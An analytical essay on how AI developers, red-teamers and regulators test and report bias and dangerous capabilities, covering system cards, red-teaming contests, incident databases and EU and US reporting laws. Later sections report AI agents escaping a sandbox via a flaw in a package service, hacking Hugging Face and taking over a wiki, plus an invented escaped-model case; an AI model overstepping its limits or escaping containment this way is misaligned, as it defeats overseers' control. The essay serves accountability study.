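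Anthropic gave bias more space. Its June card for Claude Sonnet 5 has about six pages on "bias and integrity", with about two on BBQ and the rest on political even-handedness and election integrity. The tests of hacking ability also take up about six pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the bias and integrity results as broadly comparable to the previous Opus model's. The new model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts and slightly worse on election integrity, though within the margin of error.

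| Card | Bias tests | Dangerous-capability tests include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June | BBQ, political even-handedness, election integrity | Four named hacking tests |
| GPT-5.6, July | First-Person Fairness | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | No section on bias among the first nine | Cybersecurity, rated Critical |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Political even-handedness and election integrity, among others | Chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, AI research, influence campaigns |

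The verdicts on dangerous capabilities are more specific than those on bias. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, because the model still had several weaknesses that had ruled out the higher rating for an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. To elicit Opus 5.5's capabilities in simulated influence campaigns, Anthropic used a helpful-only version. Readers learn very little about bias from "broadly comparable" unless they also have the earlier card.

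OpenAI's most recent card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, puts the assessment of dangerous capabilities near the front, whereas in the GPT-6 Astra card it started on page 71. The biology tests alone run from page 7 to page 22 (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). For one of them, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so that the model could not have learned the answers from published papers, and asked it how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI judged that both versions of GPT-6.2 reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

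The word "bias" has also shifted in meaning. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as the "lens" through which the company trains and evaluates for bias. This is reasonable to test in a chatbot that millions of people ask about politics, but a model can treat the left and the right equally and still prefer men's CVs. Counting pages headed "bias" does not distinguish between these two kinds of bias.

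A handful of cards from two companies illustrates how reporting can differ but doesn't prove a trend across the industry. Even within one company, scores are hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that results from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones because it changes its policies, graders and data.

The absence of a test from a model card doesn't prove that the developer didn't run it. OpenAI may have tested GPT-6 Astra for bias and reported the result under another heading or in an appendix, or not reported it at all. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't published a card. The tests may well have been thorough, but nobody outside Google could check, and customers were already using the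 model.

### Who gains from publication

Mitchell and colleagues expected the people affected by a model to read its model card, and thought some might use it to seek a remedy. A woman rejected by a hiring tool can't seek a remedy using an audit she never sees. Publishing audits also lets employers compare tools before they buy one. A confidential bias audit could still lead a vendor to fix its product, but applicants would have to trust the vendor's claim that it had.

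Publishing everything from a dangerous-capability evaluation could help people who want to cause harm. A transcript of a successful break-in is partly a set of instructions, and a list of requests that got past the filters is useful to anyone who wants to make the same requests.

But evaluators could safely publish much of what they know. In the practice network example, they could report that a helpful-only model succeeded in 2 of 40 runs, that they had improved its tools and instructions, and that the threshold assumed 20 tries. These details would help readers judge the result but teach an attacker almost nothing about breaking into a network. The need to keep a task secret is therefore a poor reason to leave out the number of attempts or the time spent on elicitation.

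Some results fall in between. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested how well it told dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Publishing the 66% figure seems right because, although it might attract someone looking for a lenient model, it doesn't reveal which requests would work, and it gives OpenAI a public reason to do better.

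Developers also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to attackers. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because the evidence could speed up competitors. A bad result on a bias test can damage a company's reputation or help someone sue it. Reuel and colleagues suggest that such risks make developers report less, and they recommend legal protection for companies that report in good faith. This might produce more reports, but it would leave rejected applicants worse off if the protection extended to the discrimination itself.

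Some secrecy is justified in bias testing too, to protect applicants' records and to keep test questions out of the next model's training data.

### Reports in two parts

A developer can publish a summary and give a fuller version to a few trusted readers. This would work for both bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations, though the material in each version would differ between the two.

| | Public summary | Confidential annex |
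| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias audit | Selection rates, size of each group, missing data, source of the records | Individual records, unpublished test questions |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Result, threshold, number of attempts, elicitation methods | Tasks, transcripts, weaknesses in the filters |

Bias audits and capability evaluations both put some material in an unpublished annex. In a bias audit, the annex mainly protects applicants, and the auditor can publish nearly all the findings. The annex to a capability evaluation may contain much of the evidence for the conclusion, so the public has to trust whoever reads it.

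Developers that split their reports vary in how much they hide. Google DeepMind summarises its dangerous-capability results in model cards and publishes the full results in separate safety reports, so the split mostly saves readers time. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company even admits that its estimates of harm from weapons are highly uncertain, for lack of historical data. Anthropic hid more in the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), and the public learned of the difference through METR, which had read both versions.

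An annex therefore needs an independent reader who can say publicly if the summary is misleading. METR has filled this role for Anthropic by agreement. For a hiring tool, the natural reader would be a regulator, though New York's record suggests the regulator would need staff who can check the arithmetic.

Companies could also abuse the split by moving awkward results into the annex. California's frontier law partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe what they removed and why. A firmer rule would set the contents of the public summary before testing starts. An employer would then have to publish the selection rates, and a frontier developer would have to publish the number of attempts and the result, however they turned out. If a result later proved too dangerous to publish, the developer would have to persuade the independent reader of this, and the reader could at least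 tell the public that a result was missing.

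## Red-teaming exercises that covered both

Some of the faults that developers describe in system cards were found by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. Since 2023 several organisers have tested for bias and security in the same exercise, or in separate exercises with the same format. Their reports are fairly direct evidence of what the two kinds of test can share. They are weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because most of the security tasks checked whether a model would keep a secret or refuse a request, not whether it could carry out a serious attack.

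### Twenty-one challenges in Las Vegas

In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Scale AI built the testing platform, and the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers were AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that involves the public in testing AI. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 challenges.

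The organisers' own figures are in *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Contestants who thought they had met a challenge submitted the conversation for grading, and earned points if the graders accepted it. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted and received a graphics card worth $4,500. Some challenges were much more popular than others:

| What the contestant had to get the model to do | Conversations |
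| --- | --- |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 |
| Give an employee administrator rights on a pretend company network | 1,378 |
| Call one group of people less valuable than others | 773 |
| Make a false statement based on a demographic assumption | 720 |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 |

The three bias challenges at the bottom of the table drew 1,684 of the 17,469 conversations, fewer than the credit card puzzle alone. The last one came closest to a bias audit, because contestants had to show the model's responses for both groups, and it was the least popular of all 21. Contestants had 50 minutes and wanted points, so they probably preferred the puzzle because a hidden number is easy to recognise, while an inconsistency takes at least two attempts to show. Putting both kinds of harm into one event doesn't ensure that both get much attention.

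The platform, the recruitment, the log of 164,208 messages and the labels all served both purposes without change. The organisers labelled each challenge with a principle from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, such as privacy or protection from algorithmic discrimination. But the labels didn't indicate how serious a fault was, so they don't help anyone compare an insulting stereotype with a leaked card number.

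OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the main findings of the organisers' later report. The most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many innocent requests. The organisers also concluded that people can accidentally steer a model towards a biased answer by mentioning their own preferences while chatting with it. When contestants were aggressive, the models mostly matched their tone but occasionally calmed things down.

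The published data doesn't identify the vendors, so it can't be used to determine which company's model did worst. The comparison would have been unfair anyway, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with extra safety filters around it.

### An American exercise without a public report

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage exercise that Humane Intelligence ran in the United States in autumn 2024. The first stage was held online with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the country could join, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide.

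For the second stage, the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Two teams tested products from four companies for six categories of risk from NIST's framework for generative AI. They also had to judge whether the framework was useful to testers.

Letting anyone enter and then selecting people by their results is a cheap way to find skilled people whom nobody would have thought to invite, and it works for both bias and security. But it doesn't vet them for other expertise or for trustworthiness. Someone who is good at extracting film spoilers may know no biology, and the organisers don't learn whether that person can be trusted with a recipe for a pathogen.

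The testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED. Some products disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. One model gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in certain languages other than English. The testers also found some of the framework's categories too vague to use.

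NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. Nobody has confirmed either. But if the participant was right, the security findings went unpublished because they were in the same report as material on bias. Organisers could avoid that risk by publishing the two separately. In its AI action plan of July 2025, the administration called for this kind of red-teaming but also told NIST to remove "misinformation" and diversity from the framework.

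### Singapore's two challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industry, ran an exercise on bias with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes it in detail. Fifty-four experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries, and 308 people from seven countries took part online. They tested four code-named models in English and in a regional language.

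Before the event, experts from each country decided which prejudices mattered most there. Indian experts added caste, South Koreans added physical appearance, and Vietnamese experts pointed out that age prejudice there tends to work against the young. The organisers told everyone to write as ordinary users would, because they wanted to know about bias in everyday use.

In one case a tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of different offences. The model gave each man a name from a different ethnic group and matched the names to offences in line with a local stereotype. A tester from another continent could easily have missed the stereotype.

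In January 2026 IMDA partnered with the technology company Terra Systems to reuse the format for a security problem. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) covers this second exercise, in which testers tried to make simulated AI applications leak confidential data.

| | 2024, bias | 2026, data leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | 54 in person from 9 countries, 308 online | More than 80 from 14 countries |
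| Task | Find bias while writing as an ordinary user | Extract a hidden string |
| Marking | People who know the language and culture | Comparison with the correct string |
| Points | More for using fewer prompts, with bonuses for variety | More for solving a task early |

Seven of the nine original partner institutes took part again. The organisers kept the same format, recruiting through local institutes, holding a training session and pairing English with a regional language, but they had to write new tasks and a new scoring system.

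The marking changed most between 2024 and 2026. In 2026 a string was either right or wrong, but in 2024 IMDA found marking the hardest part of the project. It needed people who knew each language and culture well, and even they disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether a model is biased if it correctly states that one profession earns more than another. Some of them wanted a sliding scale instead of a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful".

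Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, make a similar distinction between harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with the first kind and 19 only with the second. Their distinction doesn't exactly match the one between bias and danger, however. They put answers about bomb-making in the first kind, because similar information is on Wikipedia and some people would find it acceptable in context.

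Knowledge of languages helped with security as well as bias. IMDA sorted the 2026 attacks into four groups. In one group, 53% of attempts succeeded in regional languages and only 22% in English. In another, attacks succeeded more often against the English applications (38%, compared with 26% for regional languages), so safeguards are not always weaker outside English. But a team that tested only in English would have missed a lot.

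### One template at Microsoft

Microsoft's red team routinely tests for both kinds of harm. The team began in 2018 by looking for security flaws, later added harmful content, and had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a template that the team uses for every fault. It records the system, the kind of person the tester is imitating, the steps taken, the weakness and the resulting harm. The tester may imitate an attacker or an ordinary user, so the template fits bias as well as hacking.

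Two of the five case studies show how varied the testing was. In one, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning anyone's sex, repeated each request 50 times, and labelled the results by hand. In the other, testers found an outdated component in a video-processing service that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems.

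The template and the team's open-source testing software, PyRIT, serve both purposes as they are. So does the division of labour, in which the red team reports faults and the product teams fix them. Severity ratings transfer less well. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers can usually reproduce a traditional security flaw and easily judge how serious it is. With harmful content, the same prompt may produce something harmless the next time, and whether the output counts as harmful depends on a detailed policy.

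The two also need different judges. The team found that a language model could reliably spot hate speech, but the team relied on human specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. All this comes from Microsoft's own account, which omits how many faults of each kind the team found and how many the company fixed.

### Who should do the testing

As a rough rule, these exercises support using many ordinary participants with different languages and backgrounds for bias testing, and a few vetted specialists for tests on weapons or serious cyberattacks. Each ordinary participant may recognise a prejudice that the others miss, but it takes a specialist to tell a workable answer from one that only sounds plausible.

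Specialists also need more time and deeper access. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, members of the public and paid crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Experts sometimes received a version of the model without safeguards, which it would be reckless to give to 2,244 visitors at a conference. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply US government testers with models that had few or no guardrails, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

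The government has a separate group for the restricted work. According to NIST, its members include the Defense Department, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They can share classified knowledge and keep records of successful tests to themselves, whereas the organisers of the DEF CON event released the conversations from it for other researchers to study. Both kinds of test could use the same platform, but they would need different rules on who may read the logs.

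The public can test safeguards even where it can't judge capabilities. CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, with at least one success against every model. Similarly, a Marathi speaker with no knowledge of weapons can notice that a model answers a question it ought to refuse. A specialist can then judge in private whether the answer would work.

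Feffer and colleagues suggest recruiting a team from the public, giving it more time and looser instructions, and having experts assess what it finds. None of the six exercises they reviewed had tried this.

### Finding a fault and measuring it

Feffer and colleagues mainly criticise the lack of agreement about what red-teaming is, how to organise it and what to report afterwards. They also note that organisers don't seem to plan it as a comprehensive measure of a model's risky behaviour. A list of faults from such an exercise therefore doesn't show how common each one is. In the six exercises they reviewed, including the one at DEF CON, testers' findings depended on who the testers were, how long they had and what they had been told to look for. In one exercise, testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Organisers published specific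 examples from only three exercises, and none of the six led a developer to cancel a release. Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

The published percentages show how often markers agreed with testers. At DEF CON, graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42% (the organisers' slides give 45.39%). In Singapore in 2024, markers accepted 49% of the outputs that testers had flagged in English and 67% of those in regional languages. If a tester writes 100 prompts and flags 10 of the answers, and markers accept 7, the published rate would be 70%, although only 7% of the prompts produced accepted bias. Even that 7% would describe only prompts written by someone looking for bias. IMDA's report confuses the two rates when it says that 55.6% of "all prompts" about race, religion and ethnicity succeeded in English.

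The usual reply is that discovery comes first and measurement follows. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, and say that faults found by a red team can become the basis of a new benchmark. IMDA planned to turn its 2024 data into tests for cultural bias. CAISI expects to use the contest data in its own security measurements. CDO Magazine reports that the US Defense Department wanted benchmark datasets from a similar public exercise on military medicine.

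For the story about the prisoners, the second step might be to request several hundred such stories, vary the offences and their order, and count which names the model attaches to which offence. The result could overturn the original finding. IMDA noticed that when testers forced a model to choose between two groups, it may have picked whichever they mentioned first. If the answer changes with the order, it depends on position rather than on the group. Microsoft's 50 pictures per request are already a small measurement, but if half showed a woman, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

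The reply is sound, but it doesn't help if nobody takes the second step, and a benchmark built from known faults will leave out whatever the testers didn't think to look for. Planning for a benchmark can also narrow the search. IMDA limited testers to three prompts per attempt and gave the most points for using only one, because short exchanges are easier to turn into a benchmark. Testers therefore had little chance of finding bias that appears only in a long conversation.

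The criticism matters more for bias audits than for dangerous-capability evaluations. A bias audit estimates an average difference between groups, and a collection of striking examples can't provide that estimate. But one tester getting a model to complete a dangerous task is enough to show that the model can do it. Capability evaluators instead have trouble interpreting a red team's failure to find anything, which may be because its members had 50 minutes and no relevant training.

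DEF CON's organisers changed the format in 2024. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the new event was more procedural and was meant to imitate a realistic evaluation instead of rewarding one-off prompts. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They earned cash by convincing a panel from the institute's safety programme that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. The panel could then change the model's documentation. A process like this can handle reports of both bias and security faults, as long as there is a private channel for anything too dangerous to publish.

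## Incident databases and reporting duties

Red-teamers look for faults in AI systems, but other faults come to light only after a system has harmed someone or nearly done so. What outsiders learn then depends on who reports the incident. Volunteers and research organisations keep public databases of AI incidents, built mostly from press stories. Some laws also require companies to report serious incidents to a government office.

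Two invented cases help compare these schemes. In one, employers in Germany, France and Spain use the same hiring tool, which for eight months advances 50% of men and 40% of equally suitable women. In the other, a frontier model in training exploits a flaw in the software around it, gets onto the internet without permission and reads public web pages for a few hours until staff stop it. It doesn't damage or steal anything.

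### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and the site has a leaderboard of contributors to encourage submissions, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Each entry gives a date, a short description, the alleged developer, deployer and victims, and links to the stories behind it.

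The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which groups news stories about the same event instead of waiting for submissions. The OECD defines an incident as requiring actual harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or a violation of human rights. The model's escape would not meet this definition, but the monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could have led to harm.

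In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework of 29 items that any government or incident database could use. The items cover the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, and the system's data, model and task. The same form would work for both bias incidents and dangerous-capability incidents, though much of it would stay blank if the person filling it in had only a newspaper article.

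How to code incidents is less settled. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, some based on harm and others on cause, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. Coders using the AIID's scheme for technical causes attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data, but they were guessing from public information because they had no access to the system.

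*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) coded 1,901 incidents by harm, using two language models and a codebook written in advance. It assigned each incident one of 24 risk types from MIT's AI Risk Repository. The hiring tool would go under discrimination, or possibly under a neighbouring type for unequal performance between groups. The escaped model is harder to place because it could count as a security vulnerability, an AI pursuing its own goals, or an AI with dangerous capabilities. Someone who searches for only one of these types may miss it, so counts of "frontier" incidents depend a good deal on the coder.

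### What press reports miss

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six conditions for an incident to appear in a database: someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database must capture the report, which must fall within its scope. The paper's example of an incident that never reaches a database is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the pattern.

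The hiring tool would probably fail at the same early point, because each rejected woman gets only her own result and cannot compare it with the men's. If one of them sued, the case would be more likely to be included, since the paper rates the chance of inclusion as moderate for bias cases that reach the courts.

The escaped model incident passes the early filters because the developer's staff noticed it and have the logs. It goes unreported if the developer decides not to disclose it. A legal duty to disclose would therefore help a lot with the escaped model, but it would do little for the hiring tool unless someone also had a duty to check it for bias.

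Better monitoring software wouldn't fully solve the detection problem either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They think providers may be unable to detect some harms with diffuse effects, which then become known only if the people affected complain.

The databases are therefore a poor guide to which problem is bigger. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AIID is not a representative sample, because it relies on media reports, almost all in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla, with 39, and Facebook, with 36, as the companies that deployed the most systems in AIID incidents. Journalists also watch both companies closely. A funder who compared the numbers of discrimination and security entries would mostly be comparing press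 coverage.

### The legal duties

Until recently, companies had few duties to report AI incidents. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's duty began in January 2026 and New York's begins in January 2027.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
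| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No automatic publication |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Reports exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary |
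| New York, RAISE | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
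- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third item covers discrimination, and it also applies to frontier developers because the Act uses the same term for both duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a developer two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms, including a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Discrimination is not among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, so a developer may have to report a kind of harm that it was never required to test for.

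After the first report, the developer sends updates under the Code every four weeks until it has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's part in the events and the root cause. This format would suit either case, with an investigator entering selection rates for the hiring tool and network logs for the escaped model.

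California's "critical safety incident" is far narrower. It covers four things: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. New York and Illinois use the identical definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, but the shorter deadline mostly means that New York learns of the same few events sooner.

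### When the high-risk duty starts

The reporting duty for high-risk systems in Article 73 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's July 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 73 is in a different chapter.

In practice, the duty probably covers almost no systems yet, because one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until 2 December 2027, a hiring tool isn't legally high-risk, so its vendor has no incidents to report under Article 73. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, and no court has ruled on it.

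The exemption for systems already on the market matters more in the long run. It isn't limited to testing duties, so the vendor of an unchanged hiring tool could avoid reporting incidents for as long as it sells the tool. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

The amendment also changes who receives some reports. If a frontier developer builds a high-risk system on its own model, it must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The AI Office already receives reports about systemic-risk models, so on paper, companies that make both the model and the high-risk system send both kinds of report to the same office.

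### Running the two cases

| Scheme | Hiring tool | Escaped model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIID | Yes, if somebody exposes it | Yes, as a near harm, if somebody discloses it |
| OECD monitor | Yes, if the press covers it | As a hazard, if the press covers it |
| EU, high-risk systems | From December 2027, if the vendor knows and the breach is large | No |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Only if such a model contributed | Probably not, without harm |
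| SB 53 and RAISE | No | Only if it deceived the developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |

No legal duty clearly catches both, and at the moment none clearly catches either.

Article 73 is the best prospect for the hiring tool. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early-warning system for "potentially harmful patterns". But the draft would limit reports to breaches that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft's examples include discriminatory recruitment software. A tool that excluded all women would surely qualify, but it is unclear whether a gap of ten percentage points would, and the vendor makes the first judgment.

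If the vendor does report, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. An equality regulator would then learn of the problem even if no applicant had complained.

The American laws exclude the hiring tool completely, because it injures nobody and deceives nobody in the relevant sense.

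Real incidents closely resemble the invented case of the escaped model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of a sealed test environment. The environment's one opening was an internal service that fetched software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. The article also mentions a separate OpenAI model that got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, an incident even closer to the invented case.

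California's emergency office told legislators that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena explain why the law is hard to trigger. The hack involved no deaths, injuries or mass damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but using every available route to solve a task isn't necessarily deception. A hack with limited financial harm also falls far short of showing a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

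KQED gives another reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this seems too broad. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not escape. The exclusion would matter even less for a model in training. The developer could still decide that the model had deceived nobody, or that a few hours of reading web pages did not raise the risk of catastrophe, and in either case it would not have to report an incident. At most, the episode might appear in the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send the state, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the provision for these summaries.

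OpenAI revealed the hack itself and has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The companies deserve credit for that, but the public learned about these events through their decisions to disclose and Hugging Face's own detection, not through the law.

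The EU's reporting threshold is lower but uncertain. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable but think future ones may not be. OpenAI also filed a serious-incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the takeover met the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and no account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights. Hennis thinks the Code made filing easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

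Reading public web pages is less serious than taking over a wiki, so the escaped model probably falls below the reporting threshold. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that its developer hasn't yet put on the market. But the Code tells developers to take near misses into account when they identify risks and review their safety frameworks, so the escape should change the developer's risk assessment even if the developer never files an incident report.

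The European Commission can also ask about incidents without waiting for a report. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Asking for the number of incidents covers events that each fell below the reporting threshold. The same question would be equally useful to ask a vendor of hiring software.

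### Bias without a date

All the legal deadlines start when a company learns that something has happened. There is such a moment for the escaped model, because the logs show when it first reached the internet, but not for the hiring tool.

Suppose one of the employers gets 25 male and 25 female applicants a month. The tool advances 12 or 13 of the men and 10 of the women on average, but chance moves these numbers around so much that women will do at least as well as men in more than a quarter of months. With the standard error used earlier for the hiring tool, the expected gap after $m$ months, measured in standard errors, is

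$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.49/(25m)}}\approx 0.71\sqrt{m}$$

The test statistic passes 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only in the eighth month. By then the tool has screened 200 women and advanced about 80, compared with the 100 it would have advanced at the men's rate. Nobody can say which 20 women lost out or on what day. An employer who tests every month also has more than the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, because each test is another chance to get one.

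It is unclear when the 15 days begin. They might run from the day the tool went into use, the day the gap became significant, or the day someone did the calculation. The Act counts from when the company becomes aware of the breach, and if nobody does the calculation, the company never becomes aware. If the breach affects people in enough member states to count as "widespread", the deadline drops to two days, one of the shortest in the Act, even if the harm took eight months to detect.

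Databases have the same difficulty. *Whose Risks Count?* dates an incident from when the harm began if the records include that date, and otherwise uses the date listed in the database. For a biased tool, the two dates could easily be a year apart. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model across many people or deployments counts as one incident or many.

The vendor could detect the gap sooner than the employer. With 40 customers of this size, it would have results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the first month, and the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors. Article 73 therefore puts the reporting duty on the right company, but the vendor needs its customers to send back the results, including each applicant's sex.

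Bias can also appear suddenly or cause harm in a single event, as when an update makes a tool worse overnight or a shop guard stops an innocent customer because of a false face match. Some dangerous uses of frontier models, meanwhile, cause harm gradually. A model that gives a little help to each of a thousand small-time fraudsters may cause a lot of damage without any single conversation that looks like an incident.

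Lawmakers could deal with this by basing the reporting duty on a regular calculation. Every month, a vendor would compute the impact ratio over the previous six months for each group above a minimum size. It would have 15 days to report any ratio that fell below a level the vendor had declared in advance. This would not solve the lack of data on sex and race.

A simpler option is for companies to report regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong. New York City's yearly bias audit already works roughly like this. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports for unreleased frontier models too, partly because they take less time than reports tied to each release and don't encourage rushed assessments. Urgent events would still need a fast channel. The regulator sets the same kind of timetable for bias and dangerous-capability reports, but companies report different numbers in each.

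### Reporting a flaw before it causes harm

An outside researcher who finds a fault often has no incident to report, because nobody is known to have been harmed. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that software-security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but he had none for AI. For example, if a model's developer sells access to other companies, it isn't clear whether to tell only the developer or those companies as well.

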